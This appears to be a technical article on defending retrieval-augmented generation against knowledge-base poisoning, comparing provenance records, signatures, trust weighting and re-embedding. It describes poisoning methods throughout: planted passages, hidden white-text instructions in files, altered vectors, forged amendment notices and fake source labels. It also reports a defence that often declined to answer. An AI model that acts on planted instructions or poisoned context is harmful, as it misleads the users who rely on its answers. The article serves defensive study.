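# Source provenance and embedding refresh as defences for retrieval-augmented generation

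## How retrieved context becomes untrustworthy

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives relevant passages from a document collection, called the knowledge base, before it answers a question. Without these passages, the model can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date and leaves out an organisation's internal files. With RAG, the organisation can give the model a new policy or a corrected figure by editing a document. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) reports that federal agencies increasingly use such systems for tax guidance, benefits eligibility and legal information.

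In retrieval-augmented generation, an error in the documents, or in the index that selects among them, can go straight into the answer. Two practices aim to keep the documents and index reliable. Source provenance means recording who issued each document, when, and what has happened to it since, and using that record to decide whether to admit the document and how far to trust it. Embedding refresh, also called re-embedding, means recomputing the numerical representations the system uses to find documents. Because the two practices fix different faults, an operator who confuses them can spend a lot of money on the wrong one.

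### From document to answer

A RAG system works in six steps, and at each one the operator takes something on trust.

A RAG operator first collects documents, which may be internal files, purchased datasets or web pages. The operator assumes that each document comes from its apparent source and still has the content that someone once approved. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes two cases where this assumption fails. Some large public datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. An attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known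 times, so an attacker can edit a page shortly before a snapshot and leave editors no time to undo the change. The agencies estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia is vulnerable to this. Both examples concern training data, but a RAG operator who loads the same sources is exposed to the same attacks.

Software then extracts the text from each file and cuts it into chunks, which the system embeds, stores and retrieves as units. The extracted text can include words that a human reader would not see, although the operator assumes that the two versions match. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, an entry in the list of language-model risks published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a CV that contains an instruction to recommend the candidate, written in white text on a white background. A recruiter would not see the instruction, but the software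 extracts it with the rest of the text. Chunking can also make context untrustworthy without an attacker, because a chunk from the middle of a policy may lose the heading that gives the policy's date.

In the third step, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The operator relies on this model, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes attacks that plant hidden behaviour in it. The index then stores the vectors with a search structure that finds those nearest to a query. Retrieval depends on each vector still belonging to the text beside it, but *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) points out that the major vector databases have no built-in way to check this.

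When a user asks a question, the system embeds the question too, scores the stored vectors against it and returns the k best chunks, with k set by the operator. The score measures similarity of meaning and takes no account of a chunk's author, date or truth. The language model then receives the question and the k chunks in one prompt and writes the answer. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) observes that the standard design treats every retrieved passage as trustworthy by default. A false passage can therefore get from a web page into an answer without any check of its truth.

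### Three measures

The usual score in the retrieval step is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a query vector q and a chunk vector d it is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q · d is the sum of the products of matching components and |q| is the length of q. Take q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3). The sum of products is 12 + 12 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A second chunk at (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.6 and ranks lower. Real embeddings have hundreds of components, but the arithmetic is the same.

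Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant passages that appear in the first k results. If four passages in the knowledge base are relevant to a question about parental leave and three of them appear in the first ten results, Recall@10 is 0.75. A planted passage in first place would not change that figure as long as those three passages stay in the first ten. Bin Munir and colleagues therefore use a separate measure to track the rank of poisoned passages.

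Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Questions outside the target list do not count, so a system with a 90% attack success rate may still answer nearly everything else correctly and give its users no reason to doubt it. Research groups also score success differently, so readers can conclude very little from a gap of a few percentage points between two papers. Bin Munir and colleagues count a success when the answer contains the attacker's wording, whereas Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, have a language model judge the answer's meaning.

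### Four faults

Suppose a company's knowledge base includes a travel policy that caps hotel costs at 150 euros a night. Four different faults could lead the system to give an employee the wrong figure, or none.

Someone could add a page that states a cap of 500 euros. Security researchers call planting text like this knowledge poisoning. The search finds the planted page because its vector accurately encodes its text.

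An intruder with write access to the index could leave a document's text unchanged but replace its vector with one that no longer encodes that text. A company's hotel policy, for example, might then be missing from the results for questions about hotels, or appear in the results for questions about something else. An employee who opened the policy to check it would find nothing wrong.

Vectors can become stale without an attacker. If a travel office rewrites a page and the new text goes into the store, but nobody recomputes the vector, the system keeps searching by the page's old content. The old and new vectors would hardly differ if the office changed one number, but if it turned a page about hotels into one about all travel costs, the difference could affect whether the page appears in the results at all.

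A knowledge base may hold the 2023 edition of a policy alongside the 2026 edition. The older document is genuine, comes from the right office and can have a recently computed vector, but its content no longer applies.

Operators have four defences against these faults. Provenance is a record of where the text came from and how it was handled. Vector verification means embedding the stored text again and comparing the result with the stored vector. Re-embedding means replacing the stored vector with a new one. Retrieval testing means repeatedly running a reference query set, a saved list of queries with known relevant passages, and comparing the results over time.

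| Fault | Provenance | Vector verification | Re-embedding | Retrieval testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | Catches it if the source fails the admission check; misses it if an approved source supplied the text | Misses it: vector and text agree | No effect: the new vector encodes the same false text | Catches it only if it disturbs the results of a reference query |
| Altered vector | Catches it only if the record covers the vector as well as the text | Catches it if the change exceeds the tolerance of the comparison | Repairs it, but erases the evidence | Catches it only if it disturbs the results of a reference query |
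| Stale vector | Reveals it if the record holds a hash of the text that the operator last embedded | Catches it if the text changed enough to move the vector | Repairs it | Catches it if a reference query depends on the changed passage |
| Outdated document | Helps if the record has dates or names a successor | Misses it | No effect | Catches it if someone keeps the list of correct passages current |

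A hash, in the table, is a short code computed from a text, which comes out different if anyone changes the text.

The re-embedding column is the easiest to misunderstand. Re-embedding a planted page with the same model produces the same vector because the text has not changed, so rebuilding the index from a poisoned knowledge base does not remove the poisoned content. If an attacker has altered the stored vectors instead, re-embedding corrects them, but an operator who re-embeds before verifying the vectors will never learn that someone tampered with them.

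To defend against planted text, the operator has to check where it came from. Patil compares knowledge-base poisoning to a software supply-chain attack, in which a harmful component enters a product through a supplier. Checking origin and signature before admission is a remedy for both. But a text from a trustworthy source can still be false. The NSA and its partners make this point about content credentials, a form of signed metadata that travels with a file. These credentials help a reader judge whether the file is authentic but cannot establish whether its content is correct. An employee with ordinary editing rights could write the 500-euro page, and its provenance record would be valid.

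### How little planted text it takes

The best-known demonstration of planted text is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. A planted passage must both rank high for the targeted question and lead the model to the attacker's answer. According to a summary by Bin Munir and colleagues, five such passages per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. The security practitioner Schneider notes in *RAG security* that this held even in a database of millions of documents.

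Bin Munir and colleagues repeated the attack in 2026 and got somewhat lower figures. They took 100 questions from each of three public question sets, planted five passages per question, retrieved fifty passages each time and had GPT-3.5-turbo write the answers. The model gave the attacker's answer to 67% of questions from Natural Questions, 87% from HotpotQA and 64% from MS MARCO. The share of correct answers fell from 74–82% without the attack to 13–33% with it. The planted passages could make up at most a tenth of those retrieved, so the attack evidently does not depend on filling the context with planted text.

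More recent attacks need only one document per question. Lu and colleagues tested a passage disguised as an update to established knowledge against four open models of between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Success rates were 0.86 to 0.91 on Natural Questions, 0.74 to 0.80 on HotpotQA and 0.61 to 0.63 on MS MARCO. When they limited earlier attacks to one document as well, those attacks came within 11 percentage points of these rates and sometimes equalled them, so the danger is not limited to one way of writing the passage.

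These rates should be discounted heavily for a working system, because the main experiments did not search the full collections, which hold between 2.7 and 8.8 million documents. The Natural Questions index contained 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half the collection was false. For HotpotQA, the planted share was a third. Only the MS MARCO test, with 9,139 genuine passages, had a planted share as low as about 1%. Its success rate was the lowest, but its questions also differed, so the collection's size may not be the reason. The experiment mostly measures whether a model relies on a planted passage it has been given, not whether one document would surface among millions. Lu and colleagues limit their conclusions to the configurations they tested.

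Patil cites a result in which ten adversarial passages, 0.04% of a corpus, achieved a retrieval success rate of 98.2%. This rate measures only whether passages were retrieved, not what the model then answered. All the answer rates above come from models that were small or already old in 2026, so they do not establish how often a current frontier model would accept the same text.

### Where the research has gone

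Most published defences leave the knowledge base unchanged and act later in the pipeline. Xu and colleagues searched the literature from May 2020 to April 2026 and selected 135 works on RAG security, of which 64 are mainly about attacks, 56 about defences and 15 about evaluation. In 42 of the 64 attack papers, the attacker adds material to the knowledge base before retrieval. Four of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on the integrity, provenance and repair of the knowledge base. The other 52 filter what the search returns, limit the influence of retrieved passages on the answer, or protect confidential content.

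The exact ratio depends on how Xu and colleagues selected and classified the papers. Experts picked 132 of 552 eligible papers and then added three more, and each paper was assigned to the first point in the pipeline where its central method acts. The count also leaves out defences from after April 2026. Still, a different selection or the missing defences seem unlikely to close a gap of 42 to 4. The gap matters because many of the later filters look for passages that stand out from their neighbours, while the newer attacks use fluent text that resembles an ordinary document. In addition, 31 of the attacks target whole families of future questions or unknown parts of the collection, a setting that only two of the defences address.

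Stale vectors and outdated documents barely appear in these counts. Xu and colleagues left out work on the ordinary quality of RAG systems, and security research has largely developed separately from research on index maintenance.

### What official and professional guidance asks for

OWASP's 2025 entry on vector and embedding weaknesses is the most specific to RAG. OWASP tells operators to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, audit the knowledge base regularly for hidden codes and poisoning, and keep detailed, immutable logs of retrieval to spot suspicious behaviour. It also asks for access controls within the vector database and a review whenever an operator combines data from different sources. A new edition of the list appeared in August 2026. According to the security vendor Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry moved from eighth place to ninth and kept its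 scope.

In the NSA guide, the agencies recommend a signed, append-only ledger of every change to the data, so that no single party can alter it undetected, and they want whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision. They advise publishers of web data lists to attach a hash to each item and fetch the items again periodically, and people who download the data to discard any item that doesn't match its hash. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a slow change in a system's accuracy points to natural drift and an abrupt change to tampering. This rule is of little use against a document planted to change the answer to one question, because overall accuracy barely changes.

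RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, February 2026) matches safeguards to each phase of a system's life. For RAG, its *Data Provenance* page recommends filtering and scoring sources for trust, based on signals such as citation count and institutional affiliation. It also recommends using hashes and digital signatures and examining document metadata. Much of this advice comes from companies that sell data or forensic services, and the page gives no measurements of how well any of it works.

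OWASP's 2025 entry, the NSA guide and RAND's provenance page do not call for periodic re-embedding. The NSA guide comes closest, advising operators to check regularly for updates to the data behind a model, retrain the model on current data and, where necessary, delete material that is no longer relevant. This advice does not cover the vectors that a search index derives from documents. The regular audits that OWASP recommends are meant to detect poisoned data. An operator could therefore follow every recommendation in the three texts and still be searching with vectors computed from outdated versions of the documents.

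## Recording a document's origin and deciding whether to admit it

To follow OWASP's advice on trusted sources, an operator has to decide what to check when a document arrives, what to record about it, and what to do when its publisher offers no proof of origin. Patil describes a procedure for these decisions in the first version of RAGShield (April 2026), a design for government question-answering systems. A second version focuses on detecting false numbers.

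### From file to signed record

The procedure starts by reducing a file to the text that a person would see. Software strips out zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen, along with hidden text layers and any parts of a web page that its styling makes invisible. Attackers do use these hiding places. Patil cites PhantomText, an attack that hid text in ordinary file formats and succeeded 74.4% of the time across five RAG frameworks. RAGShield then measures how much of the file disappeared:

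δ = 1 − (length after cleaning / length before cleaning)

It blocks a document if δ exceeds 0.20 and flags it if δ exceeds 0.05. A 10,000-character CV with a 300-character hidden instruction has a δ of 0.03, so it passes without a flag. This does no harm if the system then indexes the cleaned text, but if it indexes the original file, the instruction is indexed too. The program that Patil tested removed only zero-width characters, so white text on a white background would probably have survived the cleaning.

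Next, the system hashes the cleaned text. RAGShield uses the standard function SHA-256. The operator must hash exactly the text that goes into the index. If the hash covers the cleaned text but the index holds the original, an attacker can rewrite the hidden part without changing the hash.

The publisher then signs. A digital signature needs a pair of keys: the publisher signs with a private key that nobody else should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. RAGShield's record, which Patil calls an attestation, has six parts:

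record = (h, s, τ, k, t, σ), where σ = sign(private key, h ‖ s ‖ t)

For the hotel policy, h is the hash of the cleaned text, s names the travel office, τ is a trust score for that office, k is a fingerprint of the signing key, t is the time and σ is the signature. The symbol ‖ means that the items are joined end to end. In this formula, the signature covers the hash, the source and the time, but not the trust score. Anyone who could edit the stored record could therefore raise a public comment's trust score to that of an official publication without invalidating the signature. An operator can prevent this by looking up the score in a protected list of sources each time instead of reading it from the record.

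To verify a document, the system cleans and hashes the copy it received, compares the result with h, and checks σ with the public key it already holds for the travel office. It must not take the key from the document itself, because a forger can sign a fake policy with their own key and the signature will be mathematically valid. The forgery fails only because that key is not the travel office's. A correctly signed 2023 policy will still pass in 2026 unless someone added an expiry date to the signature.

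Finally, the system attaches the record to everything it derives from the document. In RAGShield, each chunk inherits its document's trust label, and each vector inherits its chunk's label. When a prompt includes several chunks, the whole context takes the label of the least trusted one. A context with four passages from the tax code and one public comment would therefore get the public comment's label.

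The label a chunk inherits from its document records where the chunk came from but doesn't verify it. The document's hash covers the complete text, so it can't be used to verify a single chunk. To verify chunks later, an operator has to hash each one when splitting the document and store those hashes with the document's record. Signing the vectors as well guards against altered vectors. None of this takes much time or storage. Patil estimates 6 milliseconds and 384 bytes per document, or ten minutes and 37 megabytes for a collection of 100,000.

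### Borrowed standards, and publishers who do not sign

Patil adapts two standards. C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, provides signed manifests for digital content. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines three increasingly strict levels of evidence about how software was built. RAGShield treats the document as the software and the issuing agency as the builder.

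A C2PA manifest helps an operator establish who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. But the manifest covers the file as published, whereas a RAG system searches text extracted from the file. The operator should therefore check the manifest on the original file, then make a separate record for the extracted text.

The idea behind SLSA is useful for that second record. If the operator records the extraction software, its version and its settings, a colleague can repeat the steps on the signed file and check whether they produce the same chunks. RAGShield does not allow this check, because its record describes the document but not the processing.

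The US Government Publishing Office already signs Federal Register documents, but Patil acknowledges that most government documents have no signing infrastructure. For these, RAGShield allows weaker kinds of evidence and limits the trust score that each kind can earn.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Highest trust score | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web address checked over TLS, the protocol behind https | The file came from a server for that domain | 0.5 | The domain has a new owner, or an intruder has edited the page |
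| Hash fixed at first sight | The text has not changed since the operator first fetched it | 0.6 | The first copy was already false |
| Cross-reference | Several official sources support the content | 0.8 | The sources copied one another, or the document is too new to appear elsewhere |
| Publisher's signature | Someone with the publisher's key approved this text | 1.0 | An insider misused the key, or a thief has it |

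An operator can combine these checks. For instance, a TLS check on the first download makes the fixed hash more useful because the operator then knows at least where the first copy came from. Patil designed the three weaker levels but did not build them, so the limits of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 are judgements unsupported by measurements.

### What signature checks stopped

Patil tested RAGShield on 500 Wikipedia passages from the Natural Questions set, with 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table compares a system without defences to one that only checks signatures and cleans the text.

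| Attacker | Attack documents | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, signature checks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no signature | 15 | 13.0% | 0% |
| Forger with an invalid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Attacker who hides text in a file | 8 | 8.5% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid signature | 10 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Insider who knows the defence and adapts to it | 20 | 11.0% | 11.0% |

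The checks stopped everyone without a valid signature but had no effect on insiders. The full version of RAGShield also compares the content of new documents with that of existing ones, and it reduced the rate in every row to 0%. With 200 questions, a measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

The content comparison alone also scored 0% in every row, including those for outsiders and forgers, so signatures added no measurable benefit to the full system in this test. Their advantage is that they do not depend on recognising a lie, since a planted page is unsigned even when it is written in flawless official prose.

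Insiders were most successful when they changed documents already in the collection. Patil replaced 20 passages with copies that differed by a single number, such as 1789 instead of 1788, and the attack success rate was 17.5%. The altered passages had an average embedding similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, so comparing embeddings was unlikely to detect the changes. Comparing hashes would have detected them, but RAGShield checked documents only on arrival.

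Patil proposes recording every document's hash at deployment, periodically comparing the stored texts with authoritative copies, and requiring a new attestation for each change. The hashes need to be stored somewhere document editors cannot write to, such as the append-only ledger in the NSA guide. Otherwise an insider can replace the hash along with the text.

An admission check also cannot stop an attacker who bypasses it. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) wrote false entries directly into a graph database that AI agents query, so there was no document to check. Read-only access blocked these writes, but their other defences helped only partly.

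The design of Patil's experiment limits what an operator can conclude from the 0% figures. The program used HMAC instead of real digital signatures. HMAC is a code that both sides compute from one shared secret, so anyone able to check a document could also have forged one. The result confirms, unsurprisingly, that software can reject a document with a missing or wrong code. The experiment did not test the difficult part of a signing scheme, which is getting keys to the right publishers, protecting them and cancelling stolen ones.

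The attacks were also weak. Without any defence, they succeeded on only 8 to 13% of questions, compared with more than 90% for the original PoisonedRAG attack. One likely reason is that the outsider test used only 15 planted documents for 200 questions, so many questions may have had none aimed at them. Patil also compared RAGShield with two rival defences, but wrote simplified versions of both instead of running the originals.

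### Does a small unsigned share mean a small risk?

Patil claims a mathematical guarantee for collections in which only some documents carry signatures. If p is the signed share, and the attacker cannot produce a valid signature, then

attack success with signature checks ≤ (1 − p) × attack success without them

With 90% of documents signed and an undefended attack success rate of 13%, the bound would be 1.3%. If the bound held, an operator could sign documents in any order and the risk would fall in proportion to the share signed.

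Shrinking the unsigned part of the collection does not necessarily make an outsider's attack less likely to succeed. An outsider can place text only in that part, but its size has no effect on how close a planted passage is to the question it targets.

Published attacks show how large the gap can be. The complete Natural Questions collection has 2,681,468 passages, according to *Divide and Doubt* (2026), which follows PoisonedRAG's set-up. Suppose the operator has signed all of them but still accepts unsigned additions, and an attacker adds five passages for each of 100 target questions, 500 in all. The signed share is then 99.98%, and the bound allows an attack success rate of about 0.02%. Yet PoisonedRAG succeeded on 97% of its target questions under these conditions, a figure that Xu and colleagues quote. Signing would not prevent this, because the signature check does not lower the ranking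 of unsigned passages.

Part of the claim holds if the system refuses every new unsigned document. An outsider's success rate with new documents is then zero, whatever the value of p. The remaining risk comes from unsigned documents already in the collection. It depends on whether any of them was planted to answer a question that someone will ask, not on how many there are. At p = 1 the bound gives zero, which is correct as long as no signing key has leaked and no insider is malicious.

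Documents already in the collection can weaken the other checks as well. Patil added poisoned documents before switching RAGShield on, then measured how often attacks succeeded. The success rate was 0% when poisoned documents made up 2% or less of the collection, 5.7% at 5%, and 12.9% at both 10% and 20%. RAGShield checks new documents by comparing them with those already in the collection, so it needs a sound collection to begin with.

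The risk does become proportional if the operator separates the documents. Suppose that tax questions can draw only on an index of signed documents, and that one question in ten goes to a second index that accepts unsigned ones. An outsider can then affect at most that one question in ten, because searches for the other nine cannot reach unsigned text. An operator who can sign only part of the collection should therefore start with the subjects where a false answer would do most harm, and keep unsigned documents out of those searches. Patil did not run RAGShield on a partly signed collection, so no experiment supports either the bound or this alternative.

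### A manifest that guarded only one entrance

An organisation with no signing scheme can still keep a manifest, a list of approved files with their hashes. In a master's thesis dated November, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) tested a manifest on official guidance to UK building regulations. The hypotheses and thresholds were fixed before the first attack, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

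The test used LightRAG, an open-source program that retrieves chunks like an ordinary RAG system but also retrieves descriptions from a graph. To build the graph, a language model reads each chunk during indexing, identifies the entities it mentions and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. When a user asks a question, LightRAG adds the relevant descriptions to the prompt alongside the chunks. Two official volumes produced 850 chunks, about 12,000 entities and about 23,000 relations.

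The thesis added 360 planted documents to the index, five for each of 72 questions. A filter then ranked the retrieved chunks partly by provenance. A chunk scored 2 if its file was on the manifest with a matching hash, and −1 if nobody could trace it to the manifest. An attack counted as successful only if the answer left out the correct value, contained the attacker's value and was not a refusal.

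Without the filter, the attack succeeded in 15.7% of answers and 42.1% were correct. With the filter, the attack succeeded in 2.3% of answers, 85.7% were correct, and the system never refused to answer. In a run with all the thesis's defences on, the search still found about 55 planted chunks per targeted question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document. Rewriting the planted text to suit the defence did not help attackers, because the filter ignores a document's content.

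The 2.3% amounts to five answers out of 216, none of which cited a planted chunk. To find out how the false values got in, the thesis recorded the complete prompt for two such questions from a later run, three times each. In all six prompts, the planted claim appeared in the graph descriptions and not in the chunks. LightRAG had read the planted documents while building its index and had written their claims into those descriptions. The filter ran only at question time and only on chunks, so it never checked the descriptions.

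Yingyan He recommends enforcing the manifest before indexing, so that the language model never reads an unapproved file. Labelling the descriptions would be harder, because LightRAG merges material from several documents into one description. Under RAGShield's rule, a merged description would take the label of its least trusted source, so an attacker could discredit a sound description of escape stairs by submitting an untrusted document about them. Keeping a separate description for each source would avoid this but make the graph larger.

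The evidence comes from one author, one program and a collection of two long documents. The thesis also tested its defences only against an attack on the graph, and that attack did less damage than ordinary planted text. The leak seems likely to affect other systems that summarise documents during indexing, since any summary without a record of its sources has the same problem.

### Blocking strangers and admitting newcomers

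Checking a manifest cannot distinguish a forged amendment from a new, genuine one, because neither is listed. This is a serious weakness in building regulation, where users often need a new amendment. Yingyan He measured the effect with a genuine 2026 amendment and 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 questions correctly without the amendment in the index and 16 when it was indexed and listed on the manifest. When it was indexed but not listed, so that the filter held back its chunks, the system answered 17 correctly.

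The filter was not working, and only for that reason does it appear to have no drawback. In the thesis, the amendment's wording was traceable on 16 questions, and on 14 of them it had reached the prompt through the graph descriptions, just as the planted text had. A filter that kept unlisted documents out would presumably have given the same result as leaving out the amendment, 3 out of 20.

Admitting every document that looks like an amendment would be no better. The thesis also tested planting three invented amendment notices, each of which changed one value. All 18 answers about them repeated the false value and stated that a 2026 amendment had replaced the original rule.

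Checks on content have the same difficulty. RAGShield flags a new document as a possible contradiction if it resembles an authoritative one without matching it (a similarity between 0.55 and 0.92). A partly rewritten hotel policy could easily fall into that range. RAGShield also looks for other documents that support the new one, because a real change in policy is expected to appear in several places, but on the day of publication it may appear in only one. Patil reports no false alarms but lists no genuine new documents among the test material, so the result gives little indication of how often RAGShield would delay a real amendment.

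Signatures ease the conflict because they let a system approve publishers instead of individual texts. A manifest of hashes covers only the texts already on it, so each new text needs separate approval. If the system instead keeps a list of approved publishers' public keys, it can admit the travel office's next edition immediately, provided the office has signed it. This is the main practical reason to prefer signatures where publishers offer them. The drawback is that anyone who controls the office's key can add whatever they like, as Patil's insiders did.

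When a publisher has no key, a person has to decide whether to admit its documents. Yingyan He advises organisations to admit documents, including official amendments, only through an authenticated and logged process, and to treat the right to add them as a privileged role. An unknown document should stay out of the index until a named person confirms it with the publisher, using contact details that did not come from the document. The system will keep giving the old answer in the meantime, so a change to a fire-safety rule needs a much shorter deadline than a change to a canteen menu. Requiring a second approver for sensitive subjects would make it harder for a single dishonest insider to get a bad document admitted, though neither Patil nor the LightRAG thesis tested this.

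### Ledgers, proofs and a middle category

Other designs move or soften the admission decision. *D-RAG*, by Andersen, Avalos and colleagues, replaces the central database with a framework built on a blockchain, a shared ledger of which many parties hold copies. An earlier account of the project, *Blockchain Based Privacy Preserving Framework for Distributed RAG* (2024), divides the database among specialised communities. A shared ledger is a reasonable defence against in-place replacement, because one insider cannot quietly rewrite every copy. It does not help a community recognise a false document, and the same protection makes a false document harder to correct once it is in the ledger.

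According to Xu and colleagues, *Proof-Carrying Answers* (Shukla and Joshi, 2025) attaches cryptographic provenance to the path from evidence to answer. A reader could then confirm that the system used the passage it cites. This would expose a substitution made between storage and answer, but a false passage that entered with a valid record would still pass the check.

Ceraku's *RAG-H* adds a middle category for documents that are neither clearly sound nor clearly bad. It is designed for security teams, who collect reports about cyberattacks from sources ranging from government agencies to anonymous blogs. When a document arrives, the system checks any signature, the required fields and the dates, looks for embedded instructions, and considers the source's reputation. It combines the results into one trust score. It rejects low-scoring documents, admits medium-scoring ones with a low-confidence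 label, and admits the rest normally. The score stays with the document and affects its later ranking.

Ceraku tested RAG-H on 300 documents, 90 of them poisoned, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. The system retrieved five documents for each question. RAG-H reduced the median poisoned share of these from about 0.6 in the undefended system to about 0.4, or from three documents in five to two. This is a modest gain for a system that screens documents before admitting them, and it means many poisoned ones got in. Two poisoned documents in five is still dangerous, because one or two planted passages can be enough to change an answer.

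RAG-H also gave fewer correct answers than the undefended system, with or without poisoned documents in the collection. Ceraku attributes this to caution, because RAG-H often declined to answer or passed the question to an analyst, and the scoring counted both as errors. Ceraku concludes that admission checks and credibility scores during retrieval together account for most of the benefit, but gives no separate figures, so the contribution of the admission checks is unknown.

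## Deciding how far to trust an admitted source

A valid signature shows who issued a text but not whether it is true, which is why signature checks failed against the insiders in Patil's test. The operator therefore has to decide how much weight to give each admitted document when another contradicts it.

### Trust tiers

An operator can sort sources into classes and give each class a score. Patil's RAGShield uses five.

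| Tier | Examples | Trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | Federal Register, US Code | 1.0 |
| Official | Publications of the tax agency (IRS) or the Social Security Administration | 0.8 |
| Institutional | Government audit reports, memos between agencies | 0.6 |
| Public | Public comments, records released under freedom-of-information requests | 0.3 |
| Unknown | Unsigned or legacy content | 0.1 |

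RAGShield also sets a minimum score for documents used to answer sensitive questions: 0.8 for legal and medical questions, 0.6 for financial ones and 0.3 for questions about procedures. These minimums conflict with its limits on unsigned documents. A page on the IRS website that the operator has verified only through its web address can score at most 0.5, so the system could not use it to answer a question about tax. Most government documents are unsigned, so an operator who applied both rules today would lose much of what the agencies publish.

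The tiers also mix authenticity with authority. A record that an agency releases on request is a genuine government document, yet it gets the same 0.3 score as a comment from a member of the public. Each source also has one score for all subjects, although a travel office with final authority over hotel caps may know nothing about tax. Scoring each source by subject would fix this, but the operator would have a longer list to maintain.

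### Weighting the ranking by trust

RAGShield applies the trust score when it ranks search results:

score = similarity × trust^α

The exponent α controls how much trust matters. Suppose a planted text has a similarity of 0.92 to the question and a trust score of 0.3, and an official text has a similarity of 0.80 and a trust score of 0.8.

| α | Planted text | Official text | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
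| 0 | 0.92 | 0.80 | Planted |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Planted |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 | Official |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.51 | Official |

The two texts score equally when (0.8/0.3)^α = 0.92/0.80, so α is about 0.14. Below that value, the planted text's better match outweighs its poor origin.

Raising α also penalises correct answers from less trusted sources. At α = 1, even a Federal Register passage with a similarity of only 0.30 outranks the planted text, but it would also outrank a public comment that answered the question correctly. The formula does not protect against an insider, whose document carries the office's full score.

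Patil's experiment provides no evidence for the formula. He varied α from 0 to 3 and measured a 0% attack success rate at every value. At α = 0, trust does not affect the ranking, so RAGShield's other checks must have been enough to stop these attacks.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested trust weighting by itself, with α fixed at 1, on ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which were planted. Peer-reviewed work was weighted 0.95, government sources 0.90, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30. The system took the fifteen most similar documents, multiplied each similarity by the source's weight and kept the best five. The share of relevant documents among those five rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

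The effect on planted documents was much smaller. Across the ten questions, they took up 16 of the 50 places before weighting and 14 afterwards. Four questions improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. Under the formula, a planted document can overtake a genuine one only if the genuine one has a lower weight, so the two questions probably got worse because planted user posts displaced genuine documents of unknown or AI-generated origin. The test was also easy because the planted documents carried truthful labels. When the researchers gave them the label of a more reliable source, the weighting was less able to push them down. With ten questions and weights chosen by hand, the experiment indicates at most that weighting can improve the general quality of results, and it gives little reason to rely on weighting against an attacker.

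### Showing the source to the model

A system can also put the trust score in the prompt and leave the model to take it into account. Yingyan He's LightRAG thesis cites a test of this method from *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), in which Liang, Wang and colleagues attacked a system that, like LightRAG, builds a graph from its documents. Their attack plants a false relation on which many questions depend, such as a false claim about which technique a piece of malware uses. They then added a sentence to every text in the collection rating its trustworthiness, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. Attack success fell from 89.2% to 45.7% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

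The other defences they tried were much less effective. Rephrasing the question lowered attack success by at most 2.9 percentage points, and letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered it by at most 5.8. Comparing the reasoning behind three answers to the same question stopped roughly 10% of attacks on two question sets and was ineffective on a third. Software that looks for unnatural wording was little better than guessing when GPT-4o had written the planted text.

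The 45.7% attack success rate is probably optimistic, because the researchers labelled the texts knowing which ones they had planted. An operator has to assign labels without that knowledge. Almost half the attacks succeeded even with correct labels because, as Yingyan He points out, the system still retrieves the labelled text and the model can still rely on it. Writing the label into the document is also risky, since an attacker can write "5 out of 5" there too. The system should take the label from its protected list of sources and insert it outside the document's text.

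Labels have some effect because language models already treat sources differently. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. They measured how much the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to invented sources, compared with giving no source. Across 7,440 pairs, each shown in both orders, the models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

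All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having no source. An attacker who names an invented but plausible office as a document's source would therefore gain an advantage over a genuine document that nobody has labelled. Operators who show source labels should include one for every chunk and mark unverified names as unverified.

Asking a model to produce the trust label is unlikely to help much. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a side experiment in which a model was told to judge the trustworthiness of the retrieved documents before rewriting its answers. The score on TruthfulQA, a question set about common misconceptions, rose from 85.03 to 85.19. A label helps most when it adds information the text does not contain, such as a verified issuer.

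### Agreement between independent sources

Hand-made scores depend on someone's opinion of each source. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate reliability by checking sources against one another. Their method, RA-RAG, first splits the knowledge base by source. It then uses a set of test questions and works in a loop:

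1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
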